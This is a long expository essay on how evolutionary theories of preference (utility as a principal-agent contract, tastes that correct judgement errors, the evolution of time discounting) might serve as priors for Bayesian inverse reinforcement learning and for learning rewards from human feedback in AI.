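# Evolutionary theories of preference as priors for learning human rewards

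## Reward learning, priors and the meanings of preference

Economists and biologists have tried for decades to explain features of human preference, such as impatience, caution about risk and concern with rank, as products of natural selection. Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers what a person wants from their choices. Choices alone are not enough to identify what someone wants, so the algorithm has to start from assumptions about people. Evolutionary theory is one possible source of those assumptions.

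Suppose that every month a woman can take 50 dollars immediately or wait a month for 60 dollars, and she always takes the 50. She may care much less about money that comes later. She may have rent to pay this week, or doubt that the 60 dollars will ever arrive. Or she may want the larger sum and intend to wait for it, but give in to the immediate cash each time. Her choices are the same in all of these cases, but a program that manages her savings should act differently in each.

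The learner outputs a reward function, a model of what the person wants that gives each outcome a score. To infer these scores from the person's choices, it needs a choice model, which is an assumed rule for how a person's wants produce behaviour, including errors.

### From choices to rewards

The standard choice model in this field is the Boltzmann model. It makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its value:

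P(option) = exp(β × value of option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks it. If value is counted in tens of dollars, 50 dollars today is worth 5. If a month's wait reduces the value of money by a third, 60 dollars next month is worth 4. With β = 1, the odds that she takes today's money are exp(5) to exp(4), or 148.4 to 54.6, a probability of 73%. With β = 3, the probability is 95%.

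Economists derive the same formula differently. They suppose that a person adds a random disturbance to the value of each option and chooses the option with the largest total, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. If the disturbances are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is the Boltzmann formula. Researchers first used such models to study how people tell sensations apart and how they choose between means of city transport.

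Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), joined this choice model to Bayes' rule. Write R for a reward function and D for the observed choices:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of the reward function R before any choices are observed. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that reward function would make these choices, which the choice model supplies. P(D) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The result, P(R | D), is the posterior.

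Suppose the savings program assigns equal prior probability to two reward functions. In the first, the woman is impatient, as above, and takes today's 50 dollars with probability 73%. In the second, she does not discount the later payment, so it is worth 6 to her while today's 50 dollars is worth 5, and she takes the 50 dollars with probability 27%. Each time she takes the 50 dollars, the odds in favour of impatience go up by a factor of 2.7. The posterior probability of impatience is 73% after one such choice and 99% after five.

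Often the data are demonstrations, records of someone carrying out a task step by step, and the problem is then called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the case where the demonstrator acts optimally. Ramachandran and Amir let the demonstrator make mistakes. In their model, the value in the Boltzmann formula becomes the total reward a person can expect from taking an action now and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the same prior, likelihood and posterior, and have scaled the calculation up to Atari games, using only raw pixels as input.

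### How language models learn from comparisons

For language models the usual data are pairwise comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, which, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. The choice model is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1. In this setting it carries the name Bradley-Terry:

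P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward model's score, which training adjusts to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The reward model is typically a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. A second round of training then pushes the language model that writes the answers towards ones that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from its original version. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the language model to the comparisons directly.

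Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) describes how the training recipe has grown. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established the recipe, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model. Tülu 3, a later, fully open recipe, used about a million preference pairs. By 2026 the leading models go through many rounds of training, and their training combines learning from preferences with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Developers still use preferences to train qualities that no program can check, such as tone and style.

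*CDRRM* (2026) describes a general shift towards generative reward models, which write a critique before scoring an answer, because a score alone gives no reasons. The 2025 paper on *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of human comparisons, reports using it to train both generative models and models that output only a score. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that single-number models still lead two standard benchmarks, but criticizes their scores as opaque and prone to reward surface features. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), the reward model writes a line of reasoning, marks whether each of two responses leaks private information, and gives a preference between −2 and +2. Reinforcement learning trains it to match human annotators' labels. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write criteria for each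 prompt and another to judge by them.

All of these methods still treat a human's comparison as evidence of what is good. The rubric method gives a reward of 1 when the judge's verdict matches the human's and 0 otherwise. It still makes an assumption about human error, but the assumption is harder to see because the method has no explicit term for an annotator who chose badly.

### What a prior adds when data are few

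A structured prior is a probability distribution, fixed before the data, that favours reward functions or choice models of a certain form. The savings program, for example, might start with only a 1% probability that a month's wait reduces the value of money by a third, based on what its designers know about people. After a person chooses the immediate 50 dollars once, that probability rises to about 3%. After five such choices it is 60%, and after ten it is above 99%, close to what it would have been from an even start. The prior matters most at the beginning, which is also when a wrong one does the most harm.

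Ramachandran and Amir list several priors for different kinds of problem. A distribution that peaks at zero suits problems where most situations carry almost no reward, and one with peaks at both ends suits problems with a few goals and many indifferent steps. They also tested a prior built from knowledge of a particular domain, simulated adventure games in which a player hunts for treasure in a dungeon. Similar situations in these games tend to have similar rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. A prior with this structure recovered the true rewards with clearly less error than two uninformed priors. They also proved that, under certain conditions, Ng and Russell's algorithm, which has no explicit prior, gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with one of the priors that peak at zero.

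Human choices show the same pattern. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review a 2015 competition to predict how often people would pick one gamble over another, learning from 90 pairs of gambles. Models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better. With about 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory, but a model that mixed the classic theories matched it with far less data.

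A company with a million comparisons from the public may therefore gain little predictive accuracy from a prior about people in general. An assistant that has seen one user make ten choices is much closer to the position of the entrants with 90 gambles.

### What unlimited data leave open

Bajgar and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty about a reward function. The first is that the learner has seen too little behaviour, which more data resolves. The second is that several reward functions explain the behaviour equally well, however much of it the learner sees.

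Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Comparisons depend on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't affect them, and Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one reference option removes this ambiguity. The ambiguity is more serious in the Boltzmann formula, where β and value appear only as a product. Unless β is known from elsewhere, a person who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly looks the same as one who cares little but chooses carefully.

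*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what several kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function. Demonstrations reveal at most the average reward of an action over its possible results. Someone's choice to take the bus can reveal what the ride is worth to her on average, but not how she values arriving on time compared with arriving late. This is harmless while the chances of delay stay the same, but if they change, the learned reward function may give the ride any value.

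They also found that human error can make choices more informative. Someone who never erred would always take the better option, however slight its advantage, so their choices would reveal only the order of their preferences. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 who takes today's money 73% of the time reveals a gap of 1 in value, and one who takes it 95% of the time reveals a gap of 3. But this extra information depends on errors having precisely the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues doubt that real people fit it perfectly.

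Adding one more explanation of the woman's behavior to those the savings program considers shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose she doesn't mind waiting, so the 60 dollars are worth 6 to her and the 50 are worth 5, but cash she can have immediately gets an extra 2 when she chooses. The immediate 50 dollars then score 7 against 6, and she takes them 73% of the time, the same as if she were impatient. The program can distinguish the two explanations by asking her to choose between 50 dollars in twelve months and 60 in thirteen. If each month of waiting reduces a sum's value by a third, both sums are worth almost nothing to her now and she chooses nearly at random. If she is drawn only to immediate cash, neither option gets the extra 2, and she takes the 60 dollars 73% of the time.

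More varied questions can thus establish that she is pulled towards money now, but not whether the pull reflects what she really wants. The extra 2 belongs in her reward function if it does, and in the choice model if the pull is a lapse. Both readings give the same probability to every choice she could ever face, so her choices can never change the prior odds between them. An impossibility result extends this point to behaviour in general.

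Assuming the wrong model of how people choose can also distort the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a person who considers joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercise −16 and the later benefits 30, and a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full size. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. One step later, the rest is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home without exercising. This is hyperbolic discounting, which many behavioural studies find in people. Most reward learners instead assume exponential discounting, where each step of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value. It is the only form of discounting under which such reversals never happen, so these learners would have to attribute the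 unused membership to random error or a preference for paying gym fees. Evolutionary accounts of discounting are relevant to which discount curve to expect.

### Five things that "preference" can mean

So far "what she wants" has covered several different things. Sweet food pulls them apart.

Fitness, which selection favours, is the long-run rate at which a type multiplies in a population. A taste for sugar plausibly raised fitness among ancestors who seldom had calories to spare, but where pastry is cheap, acting on that taste may leave fitness unchanged or lower it. Decision utility is the value that guides a choice at the moment a person makes it. It is high when a woman passes a bakery after a late shift and buys two pastries. Experienced utility is the pleasure or satisfaction she gets from the outcome. She enjoys the first pastry but hardly tastes the second. The reward function is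 the score the learner assigns to outcomes. A shopping app trained only on her purchases may score sweet food highly at every hour and offer her pastries at breakfast, when she doesn't want them. Reflective values are what she would endorse after informed and careful thought, perhaps a cake on Sundays with her family and nothing on the way home from work.

In economics, a utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that describes or drives an individual's choices. Of the five, it is closest to decision utility, and some writers have also linked it to fitness. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, partly agrees with them. An animal that prefers what is biologically good for it is more likely to do it, and if such preferences are heritable they should spread, so utility and fitness will often rank outcomes the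 same way. They agree less closely in a species with culture, because people also pick up tastes for what is popular or entertaining, even when it does them no biological good.

Schulz's main objection is that biologists can compare a trait's fitness before and after the environment changes, but standard economic theory offers no way to compare a person's utility before and after her preferences change. Multiplying all her utilities by ten, or adding a hundred to each, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, so the theory doesn't determine whether she is better satisfied after she stops wanting a new car than she would have been with the car. Further assumptions can supply a common scale, but their plausibility varies from case to case. A learner that tracks someone whose tastes change over the years will need some such assumption, and fitness does not directly provide one.

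### Three claims for evolutionary priors

The most modest claim for evolutionary theory is that its results improve predictions of choice. This claim concerns only decision utility, and it can be tested by building one prior with evolutionary results and another without them, updating both on the same few choices, and comparing how well they predict the next ones.

A stronger claim is that evolutionary results help to separate what people want from the errors they make in choosing. Accurate predictions cannot establish this, because the woman's future choices will be the same whether her tendency to take immediate cash reflects what she wants or is a lapse. Support would have to come from what evolution implies about how people choose, for example that selection built a certain habit as a shortcut for conditions that no longer hold. Even then, someone would have to argue that following a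 shortcut that no longer works counts as an error by the person's own standards.

The strongest claim is that evolutionary results show what people would value on reflection. This claim requires an inference from fitness to reflective values, and in the pastry example the two have little to do with each other. The woman may accept that her craving helped her ancestors survive without seeing that as a reason to stop at the bakery.

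## Why natural selection would produce a utility function, and what it would value

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but people mostly want other things, such as food, warmth, sex and the good opinion of their neighbours. They will even have fewer children to get more of other goods. During the demographic transition, families became smaller as incomes rose. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, take this as evidence that people value many things for their own sake. Anyone who derives human utility functions from selection therefore has to explain why those functions include anything besides offspring. The main explanation in economics depends on who has which information.

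### Dividing control with the individual

The owner of a firm cannot watch the manager all day, and the manager knows the daily business better. The owner therefore writes a contract that rewards profit and leaves the decisions to the manager. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the owner as principal and the manager as agent. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, credits the economist Ken Binmore with the evolutionary version, in which natural selection is the principal, the individual is the agent, and a utility function serves as the contract.

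Natural selection shapes tastes without knowledge or plans. People whose tastes led them to eat and mate in ways that produced more offspring came to outnumber the rest. The surviving tastes therefore reflect how food and sex affected a great many ancestors, which no one could learn in a single lifetime. But selection is too slow to track which trees are in fruit this week, which an individual can see.

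A foraging model by Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, shows how a utility function combines the two kinds of information. A forager divides her time among several foods, each of which grows in several places. Write π₁ for the share of her time that she spends on the first food and p₁ for the rate at which she finds it in the place she has chosen. Her offspring then arrive at the rate

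λ(π₁p₁, π₂p₂, ...)

The function λ rises with the amount of each food and can favour a balanced diet. If every food had grown in the same places for thousands of generations, selection could have fixed a forager's whole routine, and she would not need to want anything. If the places change from year to year, no fixed routine does well. But a forager whose utility function is λ and who can see where each food is plentiful will go to the best places and divide her time in the best way, even if she does not know that diet has anything to do with children.

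Utilities also take little memory to store. To choose correctly between any two of 100 foods, an animal without utilities would need 4,950 inborn instructions, one for each pair, whereas 100 utilities would be enough. Robson compares utilities to the scores in the chess program Deep Blue, which could search only a limited number of moves ahead and then had to rate the position by features such as the pieces left on the board.

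### Why offspring are a poor guide

The forager could in principle have a simpler utility function, the number of her children, and learn by trial which foods increase it. Robson and Robalino show the problem with an example in which options A and B each give either one or two offspring. The probability of two is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. An individual who cares only about offspring tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie.

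The trials favour A outright with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. They tie with probability 4/9, and she picks A in half of those ties. She therefore commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and to the worse option a third of the time. Someone born with a taste for A always chooses it and has 5/3 offspring on average, while the experimenter's choice yields 14/9. This difference is enough for the first type to double its numbers relative to the second about every ten generations. More trials improve the experimenter's choice only slowly. After five of each option, she would still choose wrongly 14% of the time, and few people have the ten children this would require.

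The inborn taste does better only because A stays the better option. If A and B swapped which was better every other generation, the experimenter would do better. Selection should therefore produce inborn tastes for things whose effects on reproduction stayed much the same over many generations.

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, proved a more general result for an individual who chooses repeatedly between two gambles with unknown odds. The individual needs only a utility function based on expected offspring and a simple rule of thumb to achieve evolutionary success, without any beliefs about probabilities. Any rule that succeeds whatever the odds must also lead the individual to choose as if they used that function.

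In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the philosopher of economics Jack Vromen doubts Robson's explanation. The rule of thumb requires the individual to keep a running total of how much better one gamble has done than the other, which Vromen points out is demanding even for modern humans. The individuals in the model also have utilities from the start, so in Vromen's view Robson explains why it is an advantage to reason well about utilities, but not where utilities came from. There is also no evidence that human ancestors ever competed with automata whose every choice was inborn. Vromen thinks it more likely that selection also shaped how people learn and decide, for instance through inborn rules of thumb.

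These are good objections to the history, but they don't undermine the example of options A and B, which requires only that some individuals liked A more than others did. If Vromen is right about inborn rules of thumb, though, part of what selection produced belongs in a reward learner's choice model rather than its reward function.

### Whether utility is something in the brain

In the principal-agent argument, utility is a cause of behaviour, which is more than most economists assume. Robson and Robalino report that *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson, 2026) distinguishes three notions of utility. Representational utility is only a convenient description of someone's choices. Substantive utility is measurable brain activity that drives those choices. Hedonic utility is substantive and also felt as pleasure.

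Robson and Robalino defend the substantive notion, mainly by citing an experiment that Stauffer, Lak and Schultz ran on two monkeys. The experimenters offered each monkey gambles over amounts of juice, found the sure amount that it treated as equal to each gamble, and calculated its utility function from these choices. When they then gave the monkeys juice unexpectedly, the firing rates of dopamine-releasing neurons closely followed the calculated utilities. Some neuroscientists connect dopamine to learning and others to wanting, and the dispute is unresolved. Pleasure seems to depend more on the brain's opioid receptors than on dopamine, although in one human experiment eating released the brain's own opioids whether or not the meal was palatable.

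Selection acts on what individuals do, so the argument from foraging supports conclusions only about decision utility, the utility that drives choice. Extending them to experienced utility requires the further claim that the same quantity is felt as pleasure, which Robson and Samuelson put forward more tentatively.

### Tastes that correct mistakes

Small samples are one reason for a taste for food. Another is that people misjudge the evidence they have. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, study someone who must decide whether to accept an option, such as a risky meal. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. Let Δ be the amount by which accepting really changes her chance of success, and δ her own estimate of that amount. She gets a utility of 1 from success and a utility of y from the act of eating, so she eats whenever y + δ is above zero. The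 value of y that selection favours satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The left side is the average true benefit of eating when she is exactly undecided. It should be zero, because otherwise a slightly stronger or weaker taste would improve her decisions. If eating actually makes no difference on average whenever she thinks it makes none, the best y is zero. In particular, a person who interpreted all her evidence correctly would do best to care only about descendants and treat food as a means.

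Selection could in theory have produced better judgement instead, but Samuelson and Swinkels think this would be much harder. A random mutation can easily make someone like carrots a little more, but inborn knowledge of vitamin A would require many coordinated changes to the brain. Their model represents this difficulty by having the individual interpret every kind of evidence with the same rule, even though some kinds are more reliable than others.

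The strength of the resulting taste can be far from the average value of the food. Suppose the true benefit of a meal is, on average, 0.1 + 0.5δ, where δ is her estimate of the benefit. She typically estimates 0.4 when the true benefit is 0.3. The best taste for eating is positive even though she usually overrates eating, because a taste changes her decision only in close cases, and in those she underrates the meal. When her estimate is −0.2, the true benefit is zero, so the best taste is y = 0.2, which offsets her error.

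Now suppose her estimates are less informative, so that the true benefit is 0.1 + 0.1δ. The best y rises to 1, enough to outweigh any belief she could hold. Samuelson and Swinkels mention blinking, which people can consciously delay for only a few seconds, presumably because they seldom have good evidence that waiting is wise. At the other extreme, something very valuable may need no utility of its own. For example, someone who likes sex and knows what leads to it already has enough reason to court a partner.

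Their comparison of snakes and mushrooms applies the same idea to fear. Suppose that crossing a swamp full of poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and otherwise nothing happens. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom is twice as deadly as crossing the swamp once, but nearly everyone who tries it learns to stop. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe learns nothing from a safe crossing, and if she crosses daily she has about a 31% chance of dying within a year. Selection should therefore produce a fear of snakes that persists even after someone has said the swamp is safe, and leave people to learn about mushrooms more from experience.

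People's errors also vary by situation, and their tastes should too. A hunter can judge fairly well whether a trip is dangerous, but he can learn little from years of plenty about whether famine will come next winter. A strong taste for meat would make him hunt recklessly, and a weak one would let him leave available meat uneaten. The model's solution is a moderate taste for meat plus discomfort at seeing meat and not eating it. In one numerical example, the taste is worth 1/8 and the discomfort 1/4, so his incentive to eat is three times as strong when the meat is in front of him.

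If a salad is worth less when there is a steak on the next plate, a reward function that gives the salad a single score is wrong, and a learner using it will treat the difference as random error. But other behaviour can reveal the discomfort of temptation. For example, someone who is certain she will keep to her diet may still go out of her way to avoid the steakhouse.

### Which goods enter utility

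Rayo and Robson assume that the individual reasons correctly from what she can observe and lacks only the ancestral record. They distinguish goods that people want for their own sake, such as food, prestige and a comfortable temperature, from goods like money that people want for what they bring. The first kind belongs in the utility function when its effect on fitness was stable over evolutionary time and individuals had no way to know it. For example, nobody is born knowing that a partner with a compatible immune system will have healthier children, but such partners appear to smell good.

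Under fairly general conditions, they prove, selection can achieve the best possible choices with a utility function that adds two terms. One is fitness itself. The other depends on the action and carries the ancestral information. In their simplest example, fitness falls with the square of the distance between a person's action x and the ideal action, which she doesn't know. The ancestral record points to s, and λ now stands for the share of the total precision that comes from this record and not from her own observations. The utility function is then

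U = fitness − (λ / (1 − λ)) × (x − s)²

For example, if the ancestral record suggests eating 60 grams of fat a day, local conditions suggest 100, and the record is four times as precise, then λ is 0.8 and the second term has a weight of 4. The person eats 68 grams, the amount someone with both pieces of information would choose. If the two sources were equally precise, the weight would be 1 and she would eat 80 grams. Robson's abstract for a talk in the Tinbergen Institute's *CREED Seminars Amsterdam* (2014) makes the general point that the strength of a preference depends on both a thing's significance and how ignorant people are of that significance.

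Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. The hiker worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because she has to cross so many. People seldom have a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, but they often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether it is safe depends on what they see when they get there.

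Some evolved preferences may need experience to trigger them. Monkeys are not born afraid of snakes, but they quickly learn to fear them after watching another monkey react with fear to one. It is much harder to teach them to fear flowers this way. This pattern fits an extension of the model in which individuals copy one another more where the ancestral record is more precise.

### What this implies for a prior

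A reward learner typically describes each outcome by a set of features and gives each feature a weight. The priors peaking at zero that Ramachandran and Amir used don't specify which few features carry reward, but evolutionary theory suggests some candidates. A feature should have its own weight if people could sense it when they chose, if its link to reproduction held for many generations, and if they could not have discovered that link safely or in time. Sweetness, warmth, pain and sexual attraction meet these conditions. Money does not, so the savings program of the previous section would need information about what the woman does with her 50 dollars.

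We can infer much less from theory about the size of the weights. To calculate y for sweet food, we would need to know how well ancestral foragers judged the value of a sweet meal when they were nearly undecided, and no such record exists. Even the rule that worse information produces stronger tastes has exceptions. Samuelson and Swinkels construct a case in which selection favours a taste where the individual's information is relatively good, but none where it is poor.

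The form of the utility function is also open. Rayo and Robson note that their formula is not unique, because fitness depends on the action and the circumstances, so one can rewrite the same utility without mentioning offspring. In the ancestral environment, both versions would have led to the same choices. With contraception, they lead to different choices, since a person who values offspring will use it differently from a person who values only sex.

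The remaining information is mostly about the signs of reward weights. Suppose a meal planner assigns 95% prior probability to its user liking sweet food, with a weight of +1, and 5% to the user disliking it, with a weight of −1. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, each choice between a sweet dish and an otherwise equal dish that isn't sweet changes the odds by a factor of 2.7, so this prior provides about as much evidence as three observed choices of the sweet dish. It helps with a new user but soon stops mattering. A survey of what people eat would supply the same 95%, so the theory is most useful for features that nobody has surveyed.

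### Two proposals for value learning

Sotala (2016) begins *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* by criticizing economists for treating preferences as black boxes. In one experiment, children knew they would get the treats on whichever tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the tray with more treats anyway. A learner that inferred preferences directly from their choices would conclude they wanted fewer treats.

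Sotala draws on work by Singh and colleagues on optimal reward functions to look for the structure behind such choices. They model an agent that learns to maximize an internal reward and cannot observe its fitness. The optimal reward function is the one that gives such agents the highest expected fitness across the environments they might face. In one simulation, agents could not gain any fitness during the first half of their lives. The best reward function still rewarded them for practising simple skills during that time, because they needed those skills later. This could explain why children enjoy play.

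Sotala describes human values as concepts that summarize situations in which a person has received rewards, and that have come to feel good or bad as a result. Some keep their appeal after the original reward is gone, so a person could come to value money for itself even though selection never made it part of the utility function. A value learner would first identify what a particular person finds rewarding, then map which concepts feel good or bad to her, and use the map to rank outcomes. For unfamiliar situations, it would estimate how rewarding she would find living in them.

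Sotala acknowledges that the list of rewards, which includes food, pain, emotions and moral intuitions, is only illustrative. Sotala also says that the account makes no new testable predictions and does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, as an addict who wants to stop does. Sotala focuses on what people like and sets aside what they want without liking, because of an intuition that liking matters more. The evolutionary argument does not support this judgement about which wants count, because it concerns whatever drives choice.

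Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, more directly propose a starting point for inverse reinforcement learning. They informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they use Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems that all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. A learner that started with these as "implicit priors" might need fewer examples, and so make fewer harmful mistakes while it learned. Their example is a household robot that correctly infers that the family cat is nutritious and cooks it. A prior that included care would give the robot some reason to expect people to be attached to the animals they live with.

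The proposal doesn't include a probability distribution, and Sarma and Hay say they leave out the details of inverse reinforcement learning and the disputes within neuroscience. To turn it into a prior, someone would have to specify which observable situations engage each system and how much weight each system gets when, for example, fear and care conflict. The models of Samuelson and Swinkels and of Rayo and Robson show what those weights would depend on but don't give values for them.

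A follow-up, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), calls the three-part division just one possible framing and acknowledges major controversies in the underlying fields. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) offers another decomposition, with the products of human deliberation about values as a separate component. The 2016 paper also suggests testing the approach by applying inverse reinforcement learning to large collections of videos of people and of other mammals, then comparing the goals inferred for each group.

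## Discounting the future

Evolutionary explanations of impatience begin with the timing of births. A child born this year usually adds more to a lineage's long-run share of the population than one born next year, so selection should favour people who give less weight to later benefits. The size of this discount depends on how fast the population grows and how likely people are to die.

### Trading early births for late ones

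Robson and Robalino work this out for a population with three adult ages. The model leaves out men and counts only mothers and daughters. On average a woman has x₁ daughters at age 1, x₂ at age 2 and x₃ at age 3. A share S₀ of newborns survives to age 1, a share S₁ of women survives from age 1 to age 2, and a share S₂ from age 2 to age 3. If there are now N₁, N₂ and N₃ women at the three ages, the number at age 1 in the next period will be

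S₀ × (N₁x₁ + N₂x₂ + N₃x₃)

There will be S₁N₁ women at age 2 and S₂N₂ at age 3. Whatever mix of ages it starts with, the population settles into steady growth, and every age group then multiplies by the same factor in each period. Call this factor λ. It satisfies the Euler-Lotka equation:

1 = S₀x₁/λ + S₀S₁x₂/λ² + S₀S₁S₂x₃/λ³

Each term is the number of daughters a newborn can expect to have at a given age, allowing for the chance that she dies before then, divided by the population's growth factor over that time. A type with a higher λ eventually outnumbers the others.

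Now suppose a mutation makes women have slightly fewer daughters at age 1 and slightly more at age 2. Each daughter lost at age 1 reduces the right side by S₀/λ, and each one gained at age 2 adds S₀S₁/λ². The mutation leaves λ unchanged if the gains and losses balance, which requires

daughters gained at age 2 / daughters lost at age 1 = λ/S₁

The same holds between ages 2 and 3, with S₂ in place of S₁. In logarithms, the discount rate is ln λ − ln S, which is the population growth rate plus the mortality rate. If the population grows by 2% a year and 2% of women die each year, λ/S is 1.02/0.98, or about 1.04, so a woman who delays a birth by a year needs about 1.04 births to make up for it. This is because she may die during the year, and if she lives, her child will be a smaller share of a larger population.

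People choose between meals and shelters more often than between births. If a woman's fertility at each age rises with what she consumes at that age, the best plan for her lineage maximizes a discounted sum of the births her consumption makes possible. This sum has the form economists usually assume for utility over time, because the benefits at different dates add up and, when mortality is constant, the discounting is exponential.

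Foragers could not store most of their food or lend it at interest, but Robson and Robalino argue that a discount rate could still have been useful to them because they made very large transfers between ages. Adults fed the young for many years, and the young in effect returned that food by later feeding the next generation. Chimpanzees do very little of this. Privately owned tools such as bows and arrows would also have let foragers move small amounts of consumption from one age to another.

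The same rate determines when an animal should start to breed. According to *Why wait?* (2026), it should delay maturity as long as its fertility rises with age at a higher percentage rate than the rates of population growth and juvenile mortality combined.

### Rogers's 2% and its correction

Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, arrived at a specific rate from the relatedness of mothers and daughters. A mother gives up some food now, and in return her daughter receives food a generation later, when she is as old as her mother is today. At that age the daughter has as much reproduction ahead of her as her mother has now, so the food is worth the same to either of them. But the daughter has only a one-half chance of carrying any particular rare gene of her mother's. A gene for making such sacrifices therefore spreads only if the daughter gains more than twice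 what the mother gives up. If the population does not grow and a generation lasts 28.9 years, the annual rate is

ln 2 / 28.9 = 0.024

Rogers considered this close to actual long-term interest rates after inflation.

Rogers also calculated how the discount rate should vary with age, using records of births among Mormons in nineteenth-century Utah. A woman of 20 should discount a benefit five years away at 5.9% a year, and one 20 years away at an average of 3.2% a year, which cuts the later benefit's value roughly in half. Young adults have the highest rates because their most fertile years are just ahead, and a benefit that arrives after those years does less for reproduction. Mortality made surprisingly little difference to the rates, which were nearly the same for life expectancies of 20 and 80 years, because a population with many deaths and no growth must also have many births.

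Robson and Szentes (2008) published a correction, *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection: Comment*. A mother of 20 who saves for her newborn daughter needs the savings to double in 20 years, which requires 3.5% interest a year, while a mother of 30 needs them to double in 30 years, which requires 2.3%. No single interest rate can make both mothers indifferent, so most transfers of this kind will be zero, and the conditions for them don't determine the interest rate. In Robson and Szentes's example, mothers save for their daughters, but the daughters use the savings at a younger age. The rate then depends on how much consumption improves survival at each age.

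They also found that Rogers had used the wrong measure of a person's reproductive value. That measure treats all children alike, but children who receive larger transfers from their parents survive better and leave more descendants. The relatedness of mothers and daughters still affects how much mothers save, but it does not imply the 2% figure. Rogers's age pattern depends on the same measure, so it also needs other support.

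### Catastrophes and the missing 3.5%

The Euler-Lotka result does not depend on Rogers's argument, but it seems to predict too little impatience. Long-run human population growth must have been very close to zero, since a population that grew by 1% a year for 10,000 years would multiply by more than 10⁴³. With no growth, the predicted discount rate equals mortality, which in recent foragers runs from about 1% a year at age ten to 4% at age sixty. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) cites estimates of people's actual discount rates as high as 12 to 20%.

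Their answer is that droughts, epidemics and hard winters kill many people at once. If a catastrophe reduces survival by the same proportion at every age, it shrinks lineages that have children early and lineages that have them late by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which do better. Selection therefore favours a discount rate as high as it would if the population could keep growing, even though catastrophes hold actual growth near zero.

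Robson and Robalino give a numerical example based on the Ache, foragers in Paraguay. Women have 0.15 daughters a year from age 15 to age 45. If nobody died before 45, λ would solve

1 = 0.15/λ¹⁵ + 0.15/λ¹⁶ + ... + 0.15/λ⁴⁵

The solution is λ = 1.057, or growth of 5.5% a year, which is also the discount rate. For the population to stay the same size in the long run, deaths must remove 5.5% a year on average. Accidents and ordinary disease account for about 2%, which leaves 3.5% for catastrophes. A catastrophe that kills half the population about every 20 years would be enough, because ln(0.5)/20 is −3.5%. So would one that leaves 3% alive about once a century, because ln(0.03)/100 is also −3.5%.

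The rarer catastrophe adds at most one percentage point to a person's average yearly risk of death. Someone who added up all the risks would get about 3%, leaving 2.5 percentage points of the discount rate unexplained. The gap arises because deaths that occur together slow a population's growth more than the same number of independent deaths, as the next section explains.

The 5.5% changes fairly little with the assumed number of births. The same equation gives 4.0% with 0.10 daughters a year and 6.7% with 0.20. The catastrophes are much less certain. Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence that the population of modern humans' ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. But that was a single event, and the population then stayed small for about 100,000 years, whereas the example requires a disaster every century and a rapid recovery after each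 one. They also argue that such disasters could easily escape notice in the geological record, so the record can't confirm them either.

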